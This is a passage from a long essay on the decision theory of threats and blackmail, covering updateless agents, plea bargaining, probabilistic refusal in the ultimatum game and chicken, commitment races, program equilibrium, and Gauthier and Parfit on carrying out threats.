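A baseline may also have to account for how the target got into trouble. Kiener reports the philosopher David Zimmerman's argument that an offer can be coercive if the person making it is keeping the recipient from something better. His example is an employer who offers a badly paid job to someone he is preventing from finding work elsewhere. Joel Feinberg thought an offer is coercive whenever the recipient must either accept it or suffer something unacceptable, even if the proposer had no part in her predicament. By that standard, Parfit's driver probably coerces the hitchhiker, and an agent who refused all coercive proposals would die in the desert.

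Zimmerman's condition matters more to an updateless agent. Suppose a driver lures people into the desert and then charges them $1,000 to take them home, choosing only people he predicts will pay. The conversation at the roadside might be the same as in Parfit's story, but the driver wouldn't normally choose someone who would refuse. An agent's policy here affects whether she ends up in danger, as in Mechanical Blackmail, and she should refuse if the driver predicts well enough.

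A commenter under Nesov's post drew a similar distinction based on how paying affects other people's behavior. Paying a blackmailer encourages others to search for secrets, while buying from a trader encourages others to stock goods the buyer wants. Another commenter said more simply that an agent wants the threatener to choose someone else and the trader to choose her. She can therefore refuse a blackmailer on any terms, but she can't bargain as hard with a trader, because demanding too much would lose her a deal she wants. How she and the trader should divide the gains is a separate problem.

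### Whether to classify first

On one view, refusing threats is just part of a good policy, and "blackmail" is a label we attach afterwards. Nesov leaned this way in his original post, suggesting that the word expresses a verdict the mind has reached by reasoning it doesn't understand. One commenter had offered a payoff-based definition under which punishing a crime counted as blackmail, and another admitted to a rule of refusing all blackmail except from a list of approved organisations. An updateless agent doesn't need such a list to deal with the law. If a police officer says he will shoot unless she drops her gun, and he would do the same to someone he expected to refuse, she should drop it.

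One drawback of this view is that "don't give in to blackmail" stops being useful advice, because she has to work out whether to give in before she knows whether the advice applies. She also has to estimate *h*, which with a stranger means guessing how he would treat her if she had a different policy. And she will pay people who are exploiting her whenever she thinks they would let a refuser suffer.

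The alternative is to classify the proposal first and refuse if it is a threat. An agent facing unfamiliar parties can do this quickly, and others can easily predict a simple rule, which helps deter threats. But she needs a baseline for deciding what counts as a threat, and two sincere people may choose different ones. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public. If each side classifies the other's demand as a threat and refuses all threats, they will never settle. People who know her rule can also disguise their demands. Instead of threatening to hurt her, a man might say that he has discovered someone else's plan to do so and can stop it if she covers his costs.

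Kiener's survey describes a view that no single concept of coercion serves every purpose. Mitchell Berman, for example, distinguished what makes a threat wrongful from what excuses the person who gives in to it. Deciding whether to pay is another purpose, and the relevant baseline for it is how the other party would treat someone known to refuse. An agent could classify proposals by that test, using rough evidence such as whether carrying out the threat would hurt the person making it. This would be a shortcut for estimating *h*.

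How much a traveller gains by telling honest drivers from those who lured her into the desert depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose she can't tell them apart, and both kinds predict perfectly whether she will pay. She has a one in 1,000 chance each year of getting stranded by accident, she values her life at $1 million, and a rescue costs $1,000. If she refuses to pay, every accident kills her, which costs her $1,000 a year on average. If she pays, accidents cost her an average of one dollar a year, plus $1,000 for each time someone lures her into the desert. She should therefore pay every driver unless she expects that policy to get her lured there about once a year or more. If she could tell the drivers apart, she would pay only the honest ones, and the traps would cost her nothing.

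## Threats made whatever the target will do

A blackmailer who studies each target can leave alone those who would refuse. If he makes the same demand of thousands of people, he may not know or care who will refuse. In *Blackmail, continued* (2014), Stuart Armstrong gives the example of American prosecutors. As he describes it, they pile up charges that could bring an enormous sentence, then offer a lesser charge to any defendant who settles, to avoid the expense of a trial. To keep the threat believable, they must occasionally take someone who refused to trial and seek the full sentence. A defendant who announces that she never gives in to threats can therefore still be threatened, and may be one of those they take to trial.

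A prosecutor who threatens everyone also threatens defendants who would refuse a deal, so by the earlier rule for blackmail, an agent who follows UDT accepts any deal better than the threatened sentence. Armstrong reaches the same conclusion. If everyone followed UDT, everyone would refuse and nobody would make the threats. If everyone were perfectly rational and could read minds, the prosecutor would see that punishing followers of UDT has no effect on other defendants, and would stop threatening them. Real courts meet neither condition, so even a perfect follower of UDT must sometimes give in.

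### How many defendants would have to refuse

Suppose a guilty plea saves the prosecutor 40 hours of work, and trying a refuser on the inflated charges takes ten hours more than trying her on ordinary ones. If a share *y* of defendants plead guilty because of the threat, the practice saves him an average of

$$40y-10(1-y)$$

hours per defendant, which is positive when *y* is above 0.2. In general, if he gains *G* from each person who yields and loses *C* on each person he punishes, threatening everyone pays when

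$$y>\frac{C}{G+C}$$

If 900 of 1,000 defendants plead guilty, the prosecutor saves 35,000 hours. One more refusal reduces this to 34,950, so he has no reason to stop. More than 800 defendants would have to refuse before the practice lost him time overall. One of Armstrong's commenters doubted that trying someone on many charges takes a prosecutor much longer than trying her on a few. If the difference is one hour instead of ten, at least 976 would have to refuse.

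Punishing a refuser can even leave the threatener better off. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible. If each harsh sentence persuades one wavering defendant to plead guilty, the prosecutor spends ten hours to save 40.

A defendant has more reason to refuse a plea bargain if many others decide by the same reasoning. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* treats voting this way. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, but if 50,000 people vote alike for the same reason, each can weigh the effort of casting all their votes against the chance that together they swing the result. Suppose a defendant would serve two years under a plea, ten on average if tried on the inflated charges, and one if tried on ordinary charges. If enough people reason as she does to end the practice, refusing saves each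 of them a year. Otherwise, each serves eight more years on average. She should refuse only if she is more than 8/9 sure that there are enough of them. One commenter gives the example of ten followers of UDT among 1,000 followers of CDT, who would have no hope of ending the practice.

Other commenters suggested that followers of UDT could set up a common defence fund and make their membership known, so that prosecutors would pass them over. But a prosecutor who passed them over would also have to convince everyone else that he could tell members from non-members. Otherwise, defendants who saw the members go free might refuse too, or pretend to be members. Whether a prosecutor spares a follower of UDT therefore depends on what other defendants believe, as well as on what he knows about her.

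Another commenter compared the typical prosecutor to a short computer script that threatens many charges, treats anyone who pleads guilty leniently and punishes anyone who doesn't as harshly as possible. The script doesn't take a defendant's decision theory into account. Someone else replied that prosecutors follow the script because it works, and would presumably change it if it stopped working. That would require many defendants to refuse. One participant had seen estimates that 90 per cent or more of cases end in plea bargains, and calculated that without them the courts would face ten to twenty times as many trials. He vaguely remembered an attempt to get all the defendants in one district to refuse bargains. He guessed that it had failed, because each defendant would be tempted to take a deal while the others held out.

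### Giving in with a limited probability

A target can also let chance decide whether she gives in. A threatener who cares only about his average gain does as well from 100 targets of whom 60 always pay as from 100 who each pay with probability 0.6. The threshold for the share of defendants is therefore also a threshold for a single target. If she gives in with probability *p*, threatening her is unprofitable when

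$$p<\frac{C}{G+C}$$

In Counterfactual Blackmail, the target can therefore pay with any probability below 0.6. In Mechanical Blackmail, she can pay 99.9 per cent of the time and the blackmailer still loses an average of a dollar per threat.

If every blackmailer predicted this and stayed away, she would do no better than if she always refused. The advantage comes from blackmailers who threaten her anyway. Suppose 1 per cent of the people who could send the letter in Mechanical Blackmail send it whatever they expect, and the rest send it only when they expect a profit.

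| Policy | Chance of a threat | Average loss when threatened | Average loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Always refuse | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Pay 99.9% of the time | 1% | $1,999 | $20 |

She loses far less by paying almost always than by following either fixed policy. Refusing only some of the time helps much less when the threatener has little to lose. In the prosecutor example, a defendant would have to refuse more than 80 per cent of the time to make threatening her unprofitable, and she would gain nothing by it because the prosecutor doesn't look at defendants individually.

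The idea grew out of work on bargaining. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky imagines two agents who can read each other's code and will play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 points each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect. One of them proposes to defect in a single round while the other cooperates throughout, which would give him 14 and her 9. She should refuse, although 9 is more than the 8 she would get if both always defected, because otherwise everyone who reads her code will propose the same thing. But she can safely accept a bargain that gives her 10 and him 11. He gets less than the 12 he would have received from a fair deal, so her accepting it gives nobody a reason to make unfair demands.

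### The ultimatum game

Yudkowsky later added randomness to this idea. His example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide ten dollars and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who follows CDT or EDT accepts an offer of one dollar, so a proposer who knows this offers no more. If the responder instead rejected everything below five dollars, two players whose ideas of a fair share differed by a cent could both end up with nothing.

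Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* describes Yudkowsky's informal solution. A responder who considers five dollars fair accepts any offer of at least that much, and accepts a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability

$$p=\left(\frac{5}{10-q}\right)^{1.01}$$

Without the exponent, the proposer would average exactly five dollars whatever he offered. The exponent lowers his average slightly when he offers less than a fair share. If he offers three dollars and tries to keep seven, she accepts with probability 71 per cent, so he can expect $4.97.

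| Offer | Yudkowsky's responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average | People in an experiment accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 | 79% |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 | 45% |
| $2 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 | 27% |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 | 20% |

The last column gives figures that Arbital takes from the experimental literature. People reject low offers much more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. A proposer who offers three dollars averages only $3.15 at the rate people accept that offer.

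Arbital suggests that this severity could make sense in a mixed population. Suppose most responders accept a $3 offer 70 per cent of the time, but a few "doves" accept it 90 per cent of the time. The proposer averages $4.90 against the majority and $6.30 against the doves. If he can't tell them apart and more than one responder in 14 is a dove, the $3 offer earns him more than $5 on average. The other responders can offset this by rejecting more often, until doves make up about 79 per cent of the population. Beyond that, the offer earns him more than $5 even if everyone else always rejects it. The defendant who refuses is in the same position, because the people who yield already make the threat profitable.

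### The game of chicken

In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, each gets zero. They could toss a fair coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each on average, so we can treat 2 as the fair value.

If one driver commits to keep going and the other swerves with probability *p*, the threatener expects 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*). This is less than the 2 he would expect from the coin toss when *p* is below about 97.1 per cent. At 97 per cent, he averages 1.85 and the target averages −3.97, compared with −100 if she never swerves and −1 if she always does. Her policy of sometimes not swerving is meant to deter threats, but if he threatens anyway, it leaves her 2.97 worse off on average than always swerving.

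She can't set the probability correctly unless she knows how much he would lose in a crash. If he would lose 50 instead of 100, her policy of swerving 97 per cent of the time gives him an average of 3.35, and he is better off making the threat. To remove that incentive, she would have to swerve less than about 94.5 per cent of the time. At 94 per cent, her own average loss against a committed driver rises to 6.94. If she knows nothing about his payoffs, only never swerving is sure to make the threat worthless to him, and then she loses 100 to every threatener who ignores her policy.

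He also has to know her probability of swerving quite accurately. If he thinks she swerves 99 per cent of the time, he expects an average of 3.95 from threatening her, and he could not tell 97 per cent from 99 by watching a few encounters. Someone who had seen a human driver swerve ten times in a row would reasonably conclude that she always swerves, so the policy is best suited to agents who can inspect each other's code.

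### A stone with a threat written on it

Some threateners can't respond to incentives. Discussions of these games compare such threateners to a stone with a threat written on it. One view is that the target should treat a stone like any other threatener, swerving 97 per cent of the time. Otherwise people who want something from her have a reason to make themselves unresponsive too. A company does something similar when it has customers deal with an employee who has no authority to change the terms.

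But if a boulder rolls down a hill towards her car, she should swerve. Nobody sent it, and being willing to crash into it wouldn't prevent other boulders from falling. Arbital makes the same distinction. A farmer shouldn't reject the "offer" of a field because it yields an unfair amount of grain. In the ultimatum game, however, if a proposer faces a robot programmed to reject anything below nine dollars and thinks somebody designed it, he should offer nine dollars at most 55 per cent of the time. The robot then averages at most $4.95, so its designer gains nothing by building it that way.

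A target who can't tell a natural stone from a designed one has to consider how common each is. In the game of chicken, if she swerves only 97 per cent of the time, she loses 2.97 more against each natural stone than if she always swerved. If she always swerves, every driver who would have accepted the coin toss commits to keep going instead, and she loses 3 against each of them. So she should always swerve if natural stones are more common than such drivers. In the ultimatum game, suppose the other side demands nine of the ten dollars and she agrees 55 per cent of the time. Compared with always agreeing, this costs her 45 cents for each natural stone, but always agreeing costs her four dollars for each person who would otherwise have settled for five. Natural stones would have to be about nine times as common as such people before she should always agree. The threshold is lower in chicken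 because a crash is so much worse than losing a dollar.

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses stones to argue that no agent does best in every problem. (LDT, or logical decision theory, is Arbital's name for the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT.) In its version of the ultimatum game, both players name an amount, and each gets what they named if the total is at most ten dollars. A stone marked "$9" counts as a player that always names nine dollars. If an agent always names one dollar against this stone, the stone gets nine dollars, whereas a copy of the agent in the stone's place would average at most five. If the agent sometimes names more than one dollar, it averages less than a dollar against the stone, and a stone marked "$1" would do better in the agent's place.

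One commenter replied that a stone wants nothing, so the agent should respond to the real opponent, whoever put the stone there. This reply works only for stones that somebody placed, so the argument about natural stones still stands. But that argument gives no one a reason to imitate a stone. The post points out that an agent who yields to a natural stone can still refuse to yield to someone who has turned himself into one.

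### When the parties disagree about what is fair

Probabilistic refusal requires an idea of what each side would get from a fair deal. For ordinary blackmail, this is easy once we have settled the baseline, because the blackmailer's fair gain is nothing. It is harder in bargaining. Arbital proposes no way of deriving a fair division from more basic principles and says there may not be one. Even "equal shares" has no fixed meaning in general, because different people's utilities have no common scale.

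When two honest people disagree about what is fair, some of their deals fail. If a proposer sincerely believes he deserves seven of the ten dollars and the responder believes in equal shares, both get nothing 29 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's rule at least gives neither of them a reason to exaggerate. In his 2013 post, he suggested that the two sides could lose fewer deals if each prepared a list of fallback bargains, each more unfair to itself than the last and slightly worse for the other side. A side might first ask for 100 each, then accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. If their ideas of fairness are not too far apart, the two lists should meet.

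Armstrong answered with a simpler solution in which each player receives what the *other* considers that player's fair share. Suppose she thinks they should get 12 points each, and he thinks she should get 11 and he should get 13. She then gets 11 and he gets 12, which is better for both than the 10 and 11 in Yudkowsky's example. Neither can gain by claiming a larger share, since each player's claim affects only what the other gets. A commenter objected that a player also loses nothing by being mean, so if he slightly enjoyed other people's losses, he could declare that she deserved very little. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, he would lose something by doing this, and even a tiny penalty is enough to discourage him.

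Another approach does not require agents to agree about fairness. DiGiovanni describes it in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. The agents change how they bargain in a way that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AI systems could agree that if their negotiations fail, they will simulate a war and abide by the result instead of fighting a real one. Each would make the same demands as before, but failure would do less damage.

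The game of chicken shows why that condition about demands matters. Suppose the drivers replace the crash with a simulated one in which each loses only 10. If the target still swerves 97 per cent of the time, a driver who commits to keep going now averages 4.55, well above the fair value of 2. The milder crash no longer deters drivers from making that commitment. DiGiovanni answers that an agent should join such a scheme only if the other side will not demand more as a result. The agent then needs a way to check what the other side would have demanded without the scheme, and he lists this as a question for further research.

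### When the threatener ignores the target's policy

DiGiovanni had raised a more basic objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). It concerns the "Fair Policy", his name for the advice to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. The policy prevents conflict if practically every capable agent adopts it, or if the other side chooses the best response to whatever policy it faces, but he finds neither assumption plausible.

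Agents might not all adopt the Fair Policy, because they may have to make important bargaining decisions before they are very good at bargaining. Even if they all follow the same decision theory, they may model the situation differently or attend to different evidence. The best policy also depends on whom an agent expects to meet. An agent whose past opponents mostly gave in could reasonably conclude that large demands work.

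DiGiovanni applies the same objection to Yudkowsky's lists of fallback bargains, using an example with two AI systems, Friendly, which shares human values, and Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if there is no agreed procedure, but worries that Friendly would demand more if both sides knew the procedure would spare them a costly fight. Clippy therefore declines to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but Clippy would have trouble verifying a promise about what Friendly would have done in other circumstances.

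DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he objects that the Fair Policy doesn't guarantee it. In the game of chicken, swerving 97 per cent of the time deters the other driver only if he takes that figure into account before he commits. The target refuses to let his commitment change her policy, to avoid being exploited, and he may ignore her policy for the same reason.

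## When the blackmailer has committed too

A target who commits to refusing hopes that the blackmailer will respond to her commitment, but he may have made his own and hope that she will respond to it. In *The Blackmail Equation*, Stuart Armstrong gives his understanding of a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. In the model, Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair, and he threatens to reveal it unless she pays him, though the scandal would ruin him as well.

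The Countess can pay or not, and the Baron can then reveal the affair or keep silent. Each cell gives his payoff followed by hers.

| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron keeps silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Revealing the affair leaves the Baron 100 worse off, whether or not the Countess has paid. If he were free to decide after learning whether she had paid, he would always keep silent, so she would have no reason to pay. To get any money, he has to commit beforehand to a response to each of her choices, which gives him four possible tactics. In the model, he considers each in turn, assuming that the Countess will know which one he has adopted and will do what is best for her.

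| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she does not | Her best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | silent | reveal | pay | 10, −10 |
| Not a word | silent | silent | do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | reveal | reveal | do not pay | −100, −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | reveal | silent | do not pay | 0, 0 |

The Baron blackmails her, and she pays. Because he is certain that she will, he doesn't care how much carrying out the threat would hurt him. Armstrong notes that he could just as well threaten to reveal the affair and then burn down his own palace, as long as he could commit to it.

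This result requires the Countess to treat the Baron's tactic as a fact she cannot influence, and the Baron to know that she does. His response depends on what she does, while she can only pay or not pay. Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the agent. Armstrong argues that two agents can't have it over each other, because neither would then be treating the other's decision as fixed. But a third person could have it over the Baron. If the Countess's brother, the Archduke, commits to shooting the Baron for blackmailing her or revealing the affair, the Baron leaves her alone.

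The Countess could protect herself equally well if she had this advantage over the Baron. If she refuses to pay under all four tactics and he treats her refusal as fixed, blackmail is worth −100 to him and silence is worth 0, so he keeps silent and she loses nothing.

### Whether anyone commits first

One of Armstrong's readers asked why the Countess could not have committed never to respond to blackmail. Another answered that whoever commits first wins. Once the Baron has committed, a later commitment by the Countess is useless, because she must expect him to carry out his threat anyway. Her commitment helps only if he knows about it before he makes the threat, so if all commitments are public, a threat from him means that she had not committed to refusing.

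A third reader replied that neither side commits "first", because an agent's source code already determines what she will do in every situation. "Making a commitment" can then only mean informing others of a strategy she already had. Another participant objected that people's strategies do change, since someone might lack the nerve for a plan at ten o'clock and be resolved on it by eleven. But he agreed that he would pay in counterfactual mugging even if the predictor had tossed the coin a thousand years ago, before he could have committed to anything.

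By the end of the exchange, the claim that "whoever commits first wins" had narrowed. The Baron wins if the Countess learns of his commitment before making her own and then decides to make an exception for him. If her strategy allows no exceptions, he gains nothing by announcing his commitment early. One reader drew from this the rule that whenever you wish you could go back and bind yourself to do something, you should just do it.

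That rule is close to what UDT recommends, but the Baron can follow it too. When he learns that the Countess refuses all blackmail, he may wish he had been a blackmailer whom no refusal could deter. Their order in time doesn't determine which of them should adjust to the other. Each can also claim logical priority, because each can base a choice on a prediction of the other's.

### The same contest between programs

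Suppose a new mayor has many secrets and lives in a world where nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. She broadcasts a session in which a hypnotist makes her unable to give in to blackmail. This works so well that every later mayor plans to do the same on the first day in office. Before one of them can do so, the local crime boss sends her a video in which a hypnotist makes him blackmail her whether or not she undergoes hypnosis. If she gives in, she loses 10 and he gains 20. If she refuses, she loses 100 and he loses 1. The contest is easier to follow if we replace the two people with programs.

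Let the boss's program output 1 if he threatens the mayor and 0 if he doesn't, and let her program output 1 if she gives in and 0 if she refuses.

| Boss's program | Mayor's program | Outcome | Boss, mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten only if she would then pay | Refuse a boss who runs a conditional program, pay any other | No threat | 0, 0 |
| Always threaten | Refuse a boss who runs a conditional program, pay any other | She pays | 20, −10 |
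| Always threaten | Always refuse | She refuses his threat | −1, −100 |
| Run the mayor's program, and threaten only if she would pay | Run the boss's program, and refuse only if he would then leave her alone | Neither program halts | none |

The mayor runs the same program in the first two rows. It protects her from a boss who responds to her policy, but it also gives him a reason to stop responding to it. In the last row, the boss's program runs the mayor's to find out what she will do, but hers runs his in turn, so neither ever finishes.

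These examples suggest that threatening and refusing are logically symmetric. The programs would run the same way whatever the ones and zeros stood for. Suppose someone proved, using only the way commitments depend on one another, that a target can always protect herself. Swapping the labels would turn this into a proof that a blackmailer can always get his way. The two conclusions can't both be true, so no such proof exists.

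That rules out a general solution based only on the order or form of the commitments, but not one based on payoffs, because swapping the labels doesn't swap what each party stands to lose. In this story, however, the payoffs favour the boss, who loses 1 if the mayor refuses, while the mayor loses 100.

### Why each side might ignore the other

DiGiovanni's point that each side has the same reason to ignore the other's policy applies to updateless agents too. As he argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, two updateless agents who ignore each other's commitments are back in a simultaneous game of chicken. Each has reason to hold out if their own prior makes it likely enough that the other will give way. A reader suggested that an agent who sees that the other side has committed to refusing high demands should ask for less. DiGiovanni replied that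 someone committed to a high demand could use the same reasoning to expect the other side to accept it.

The Baron and the Countess could both reason carefully and still end up with the worst outcome. Let *s* be her probability that he would leave a refuser alone. If he wouldn't, he threatens her whatever her policy is. A policy of paying costs her 10, and a policy of refusing costs 100(1 − *s*) on average, so refusing is better when *s* is above 0.9. Let *t* be his probability that she would pay a blackmailer who had really committed himself. Committing is then worth

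$$10t-100(1-t)$$

to him, which is positive when *t* is above about 0.91.

Suppose *s* and *t* are both 0.95. The Countess expects to lose 5 by refusing and 10 by paying, so she commits to refusing. The Baron expects to gain 4.5 by committing to blackmail, so he does. Each then loses 100. Both calculated correctly, but each was too confident that the other would give way. As DiGiovanni points out, nothing guarantees that two updateless agents will have the same prior.

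One reply is that the two sides may have different amounts to lose. As before, *D* is the demand, *H* the harm to her and *C* the cost to him of carrying out the threat. She should refuse if *s* is above 1 − *D/H*. His threshold for *t* is the same as the prosecutor's, *C*/(*D* + *C*), with the demand as his gain. With *H* fixed at 100, the thresholds are:

| *D* | *C* | She refuses if *s* is above | He commits if *t* is above |
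|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

As in Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer who would be ruined by carrying out his threat has to be very sure of payment, while one who would lose little has little reason to back down. A larger demand makes refusing more attractive to the victim, but it also lowers the chance of payment the blackmailer needs to make committing worthwhile. The crime boss, who gains 20 if the mayor pays and loses only 1 if she refuses, should commit if he thinks she has more than about a 5 per cent chance of paying.

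Targets who share a policy of refusing can also help one another, because each refusal discourages threats against the rest. Blackmailers have a similar common interest, because each threat they carry out makes other threats more believable. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

Another difference favours the threatener. If we hold his behaviour fixed, a policy of refusing is never better for the Countess than a policy of paying. It costs her 90 more if he threatens her and makes no difference if he doesn't. Refusing can therefore benefit her only by making him less likely to threaten her. One of Armstrong's readers proposed that she pay only blackmailers who would threaten her whatever her policy was, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way. She would then refuse the hypnotised crime boss, which might discourage other bosses from visiting a hypnotist, but she would still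 lose 100 to the one who already had.

### What agents can gain by reading each other's code

Game theorists have studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3. A program proposed by McAfee cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two players who submit it get 2 each. If one of them switches to any other program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

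DiGiovanni uses this example to show that agents who follow CDT can cooperate too. The programs physically read each other, so submitting one that cooperates conditionally causes the other to cooperate, and the agents don't need logical counterfactuals. McAfee's program is fragile because an extra space in one copy would make both defect. A more flexible program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem guarantees that two such programs will find these proofs.

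Another method avoids the endless loop by giving each program a small chance of ending the simulation. Suppose a program cooperates 1 per cent of the time and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation, and each earlier program in the chain copies it.

The same method stops the loop between the boss and the mayor but does not settle their conflict. Suppose that 1 per cent of the time, his program simply threatens and hers simply refuses. The rest of the time, his program runs hers and threatens if she pays, while hers runs his and pays if he threatens. Both programs now halt, but his ends up threatening, and hers refusing, slightly more than half the time. If their random draws are independent, the boss threatens and the mayor refuses in about a quarter of their encounters.

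In the contest between the Baron and the Countess, program equilibrium allows both blackmail and peace. Suppose his program keeps silent if hers is a particular paying program and otherwise reveals the affair, while hers pays if his is that blackmailing program and otherwise doesn't. The blackmail is stable because if either switched to another program, he would get at most 0 instead of 10, or she would lose at least 100 instead of 10. Peace is also stable if his program always keeps silent and hers never pays, because neither can gain by switching.

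A more general result, known as a folk theorem, is roughly that conditional commitments can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The Baron can always get 0 by keeping silent, and he can hold the Countess to −100 by revealing the affair. If they can choose the size of the payment, she can therefore pay anything from 0 to 100 in equilibrium. DiGiovanni distinguishes problems in which agents agree on which outcome to aim for from bargaining problems, in which they don't. Agents can solve the first kind by reading each other's code, but in bargaining problems they may still commit to incompatible demands.

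### Whether to carry out a failed threat

Suppose the Baron commits to blackmail because he puts *t* at 0.95, and the Countess refuses. Revealing the affair would now leave him 100 worse off. If he follows CDT or EDT and is still free to choose, he keeps silent. If he follows UDT, he reveals the affair, because by his prior, threatening her and carrying out the threat if she refused had an expected value of 4.5, compared with 0 for leaving her alone.

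This assumes that the Countess could tell whether he would carry out the threat. If she could see only his announcement, and it was just as likely to make her pay, bluffing would be worth 9.5, and UDT would recommend making the threat but not carrying it out.

Gauthier once held a view of failed threats much like UDT's. He thought an agent should carry out a failed threat if making it was rational given what she knew at the time, and if she now faces the situation she expected to face if it failed. He gives up this view in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994). In his example, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. The one who lives further along it plans to stop helping, because he knows that his neighbour needs the lane and will maintain their shared stretch alone if necessary. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair if he stops. If he stops anyway, carrying out her threat leaves her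 worse off than maintaining the stretch herself, which is what she would have done if she had never made the threat.

Gauthier contrasts this with a farmer who promises to help with a neighbour's harvest if the neighbour first helps with his. Once he has received the help, he would do better to break his promise, but keeping it still leaves him better off than if he had made no promise and harvested alone. As MacIntosh (2022) summarises Gauthier's principle, it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed the intention. The farmer should therefore keep his promise, but the neighbour with the lane should not carry out her threat. If she knows this about herself, she can't sincerely make the threat.

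Applied to one promise at a time, the principle would also prevent some useful agreements. Gauthier imagines a farmer who ends up with 5 if his neighbour doesn't help him. If the neighbour helps and the farmer returns the help, the farmer has an 80 per cent chance of ending up with 8 and a 20 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. Promising to return the help is therefore worth 6.4 on average, but the neighbour won't help unless the farmer will keep his word even if he is unlucky.

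Gauthier's solution is to judge the act as part of a wider policy. A firm can rationally retaliate against a competitor who cuts prices, even at a loss, if its policy of retaliating makes it better off overall. Similarly, if fifteen people have already paid the Baron 10 each and the Countess refuses, revealing the affair still leaves him 50 better off than if he had never blackmailed anyone. Under Gauthier's theory, he may then carry out the threat, but he should keep silent if the Countess is his only target.

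The same reasoning applies to the Countess. If she would otherwise have paid every blackmailer, a refusal that costs her 100 leaves her better off overall only if her policy has spared her at least ten other demands for 10. But under UDT, she can refuse even the first threat she receives if that policy was best by her prior.

Gauthier also rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, whose failure would harm the threatener more than the whole policy could benefit him. UDT has no such limit, so it can require an agent to carry out a disastrous threat that had seemed very unlikely to fail. An agent following Gauthier's principle would also refuse to pay in a single counterfactual mugging once the coin had landed tails. His 1994 theory therefore differs from UDT, even though Soares and Fallenstein count him among its forerunners. Gauthier adds that threats may make sense only against people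 who are not fully rational, since a rational target might adopt a policy of resisting them.

David Lewis had already objected to Gauthier's earlier view. In *Devil's Bargains*, he agreed with most of Gauthier's paper on nuclear deterrence but rejected what he called its vital part. Lewis thought it could be rational to form an intention to retaliate even though retaliating would not be rational.

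### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

Parfit, too, separates the value of being disposed to do something from the rationality of doing it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit calls someone a threat-fulfiller if he always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him. Suppose everyone is transparent (unable to deceive others) and otherwise acts only in their own interests. Someone then benefits greatly from becoming a threat-fulfiller, because other people will believe any threat he makes. They can protect themselves by becoming threat-ignorers, who never give in to threats, even when refusing is worse for them.

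Parfit imagines two transparent people on a desert island. The man makes himself a threat-fulfiller and forces the woman to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. She can't escape by killing him, because the bomb will explode unless he regularly dials a secret number. She ends her slavery by making herself a threat-ignorer. But one day he forgets that she has changed and demands a coconut she has just picked. She refuses, and he blows them both up.

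Parfit thinks it was rational for her to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut. Under UDT, refusing can also be right. Suppose a life of slavery is as bad for her as losing 50 and death is as bad as losing 100. Refusing is the better policy if the chance of such a fatal lapse is below one half, and Parfit says the risk is small. She would do better still with a policy of giving in when the man has truly forgotten, if he couldn't exploit it by making himself forget. Parfit stipulates in a later paper that no qualified disposition would have protected her as well as an unqualified one.

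That paper, Parfit (2001), *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, also deals with Gauthier's attempts to avoid the conclusion that she should die for a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, but later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. Parfit therefore changes the story so that being a threat-ignorer once saved her life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If she hands over the coconut, she will soon be free. On Gauthier's revised view, she should still refuse, because the years she has gained from the disposition outweigh what she is about to lose.

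Gauthier could instead require that having the disposition benefit her now. She could then give up the coconut, but she could also break a promise whenever being trustworthy was no longer useful and nobody would find out. Parfit points out that this would undermine Gauthier's main aim of showing that keeping such promises is rational.

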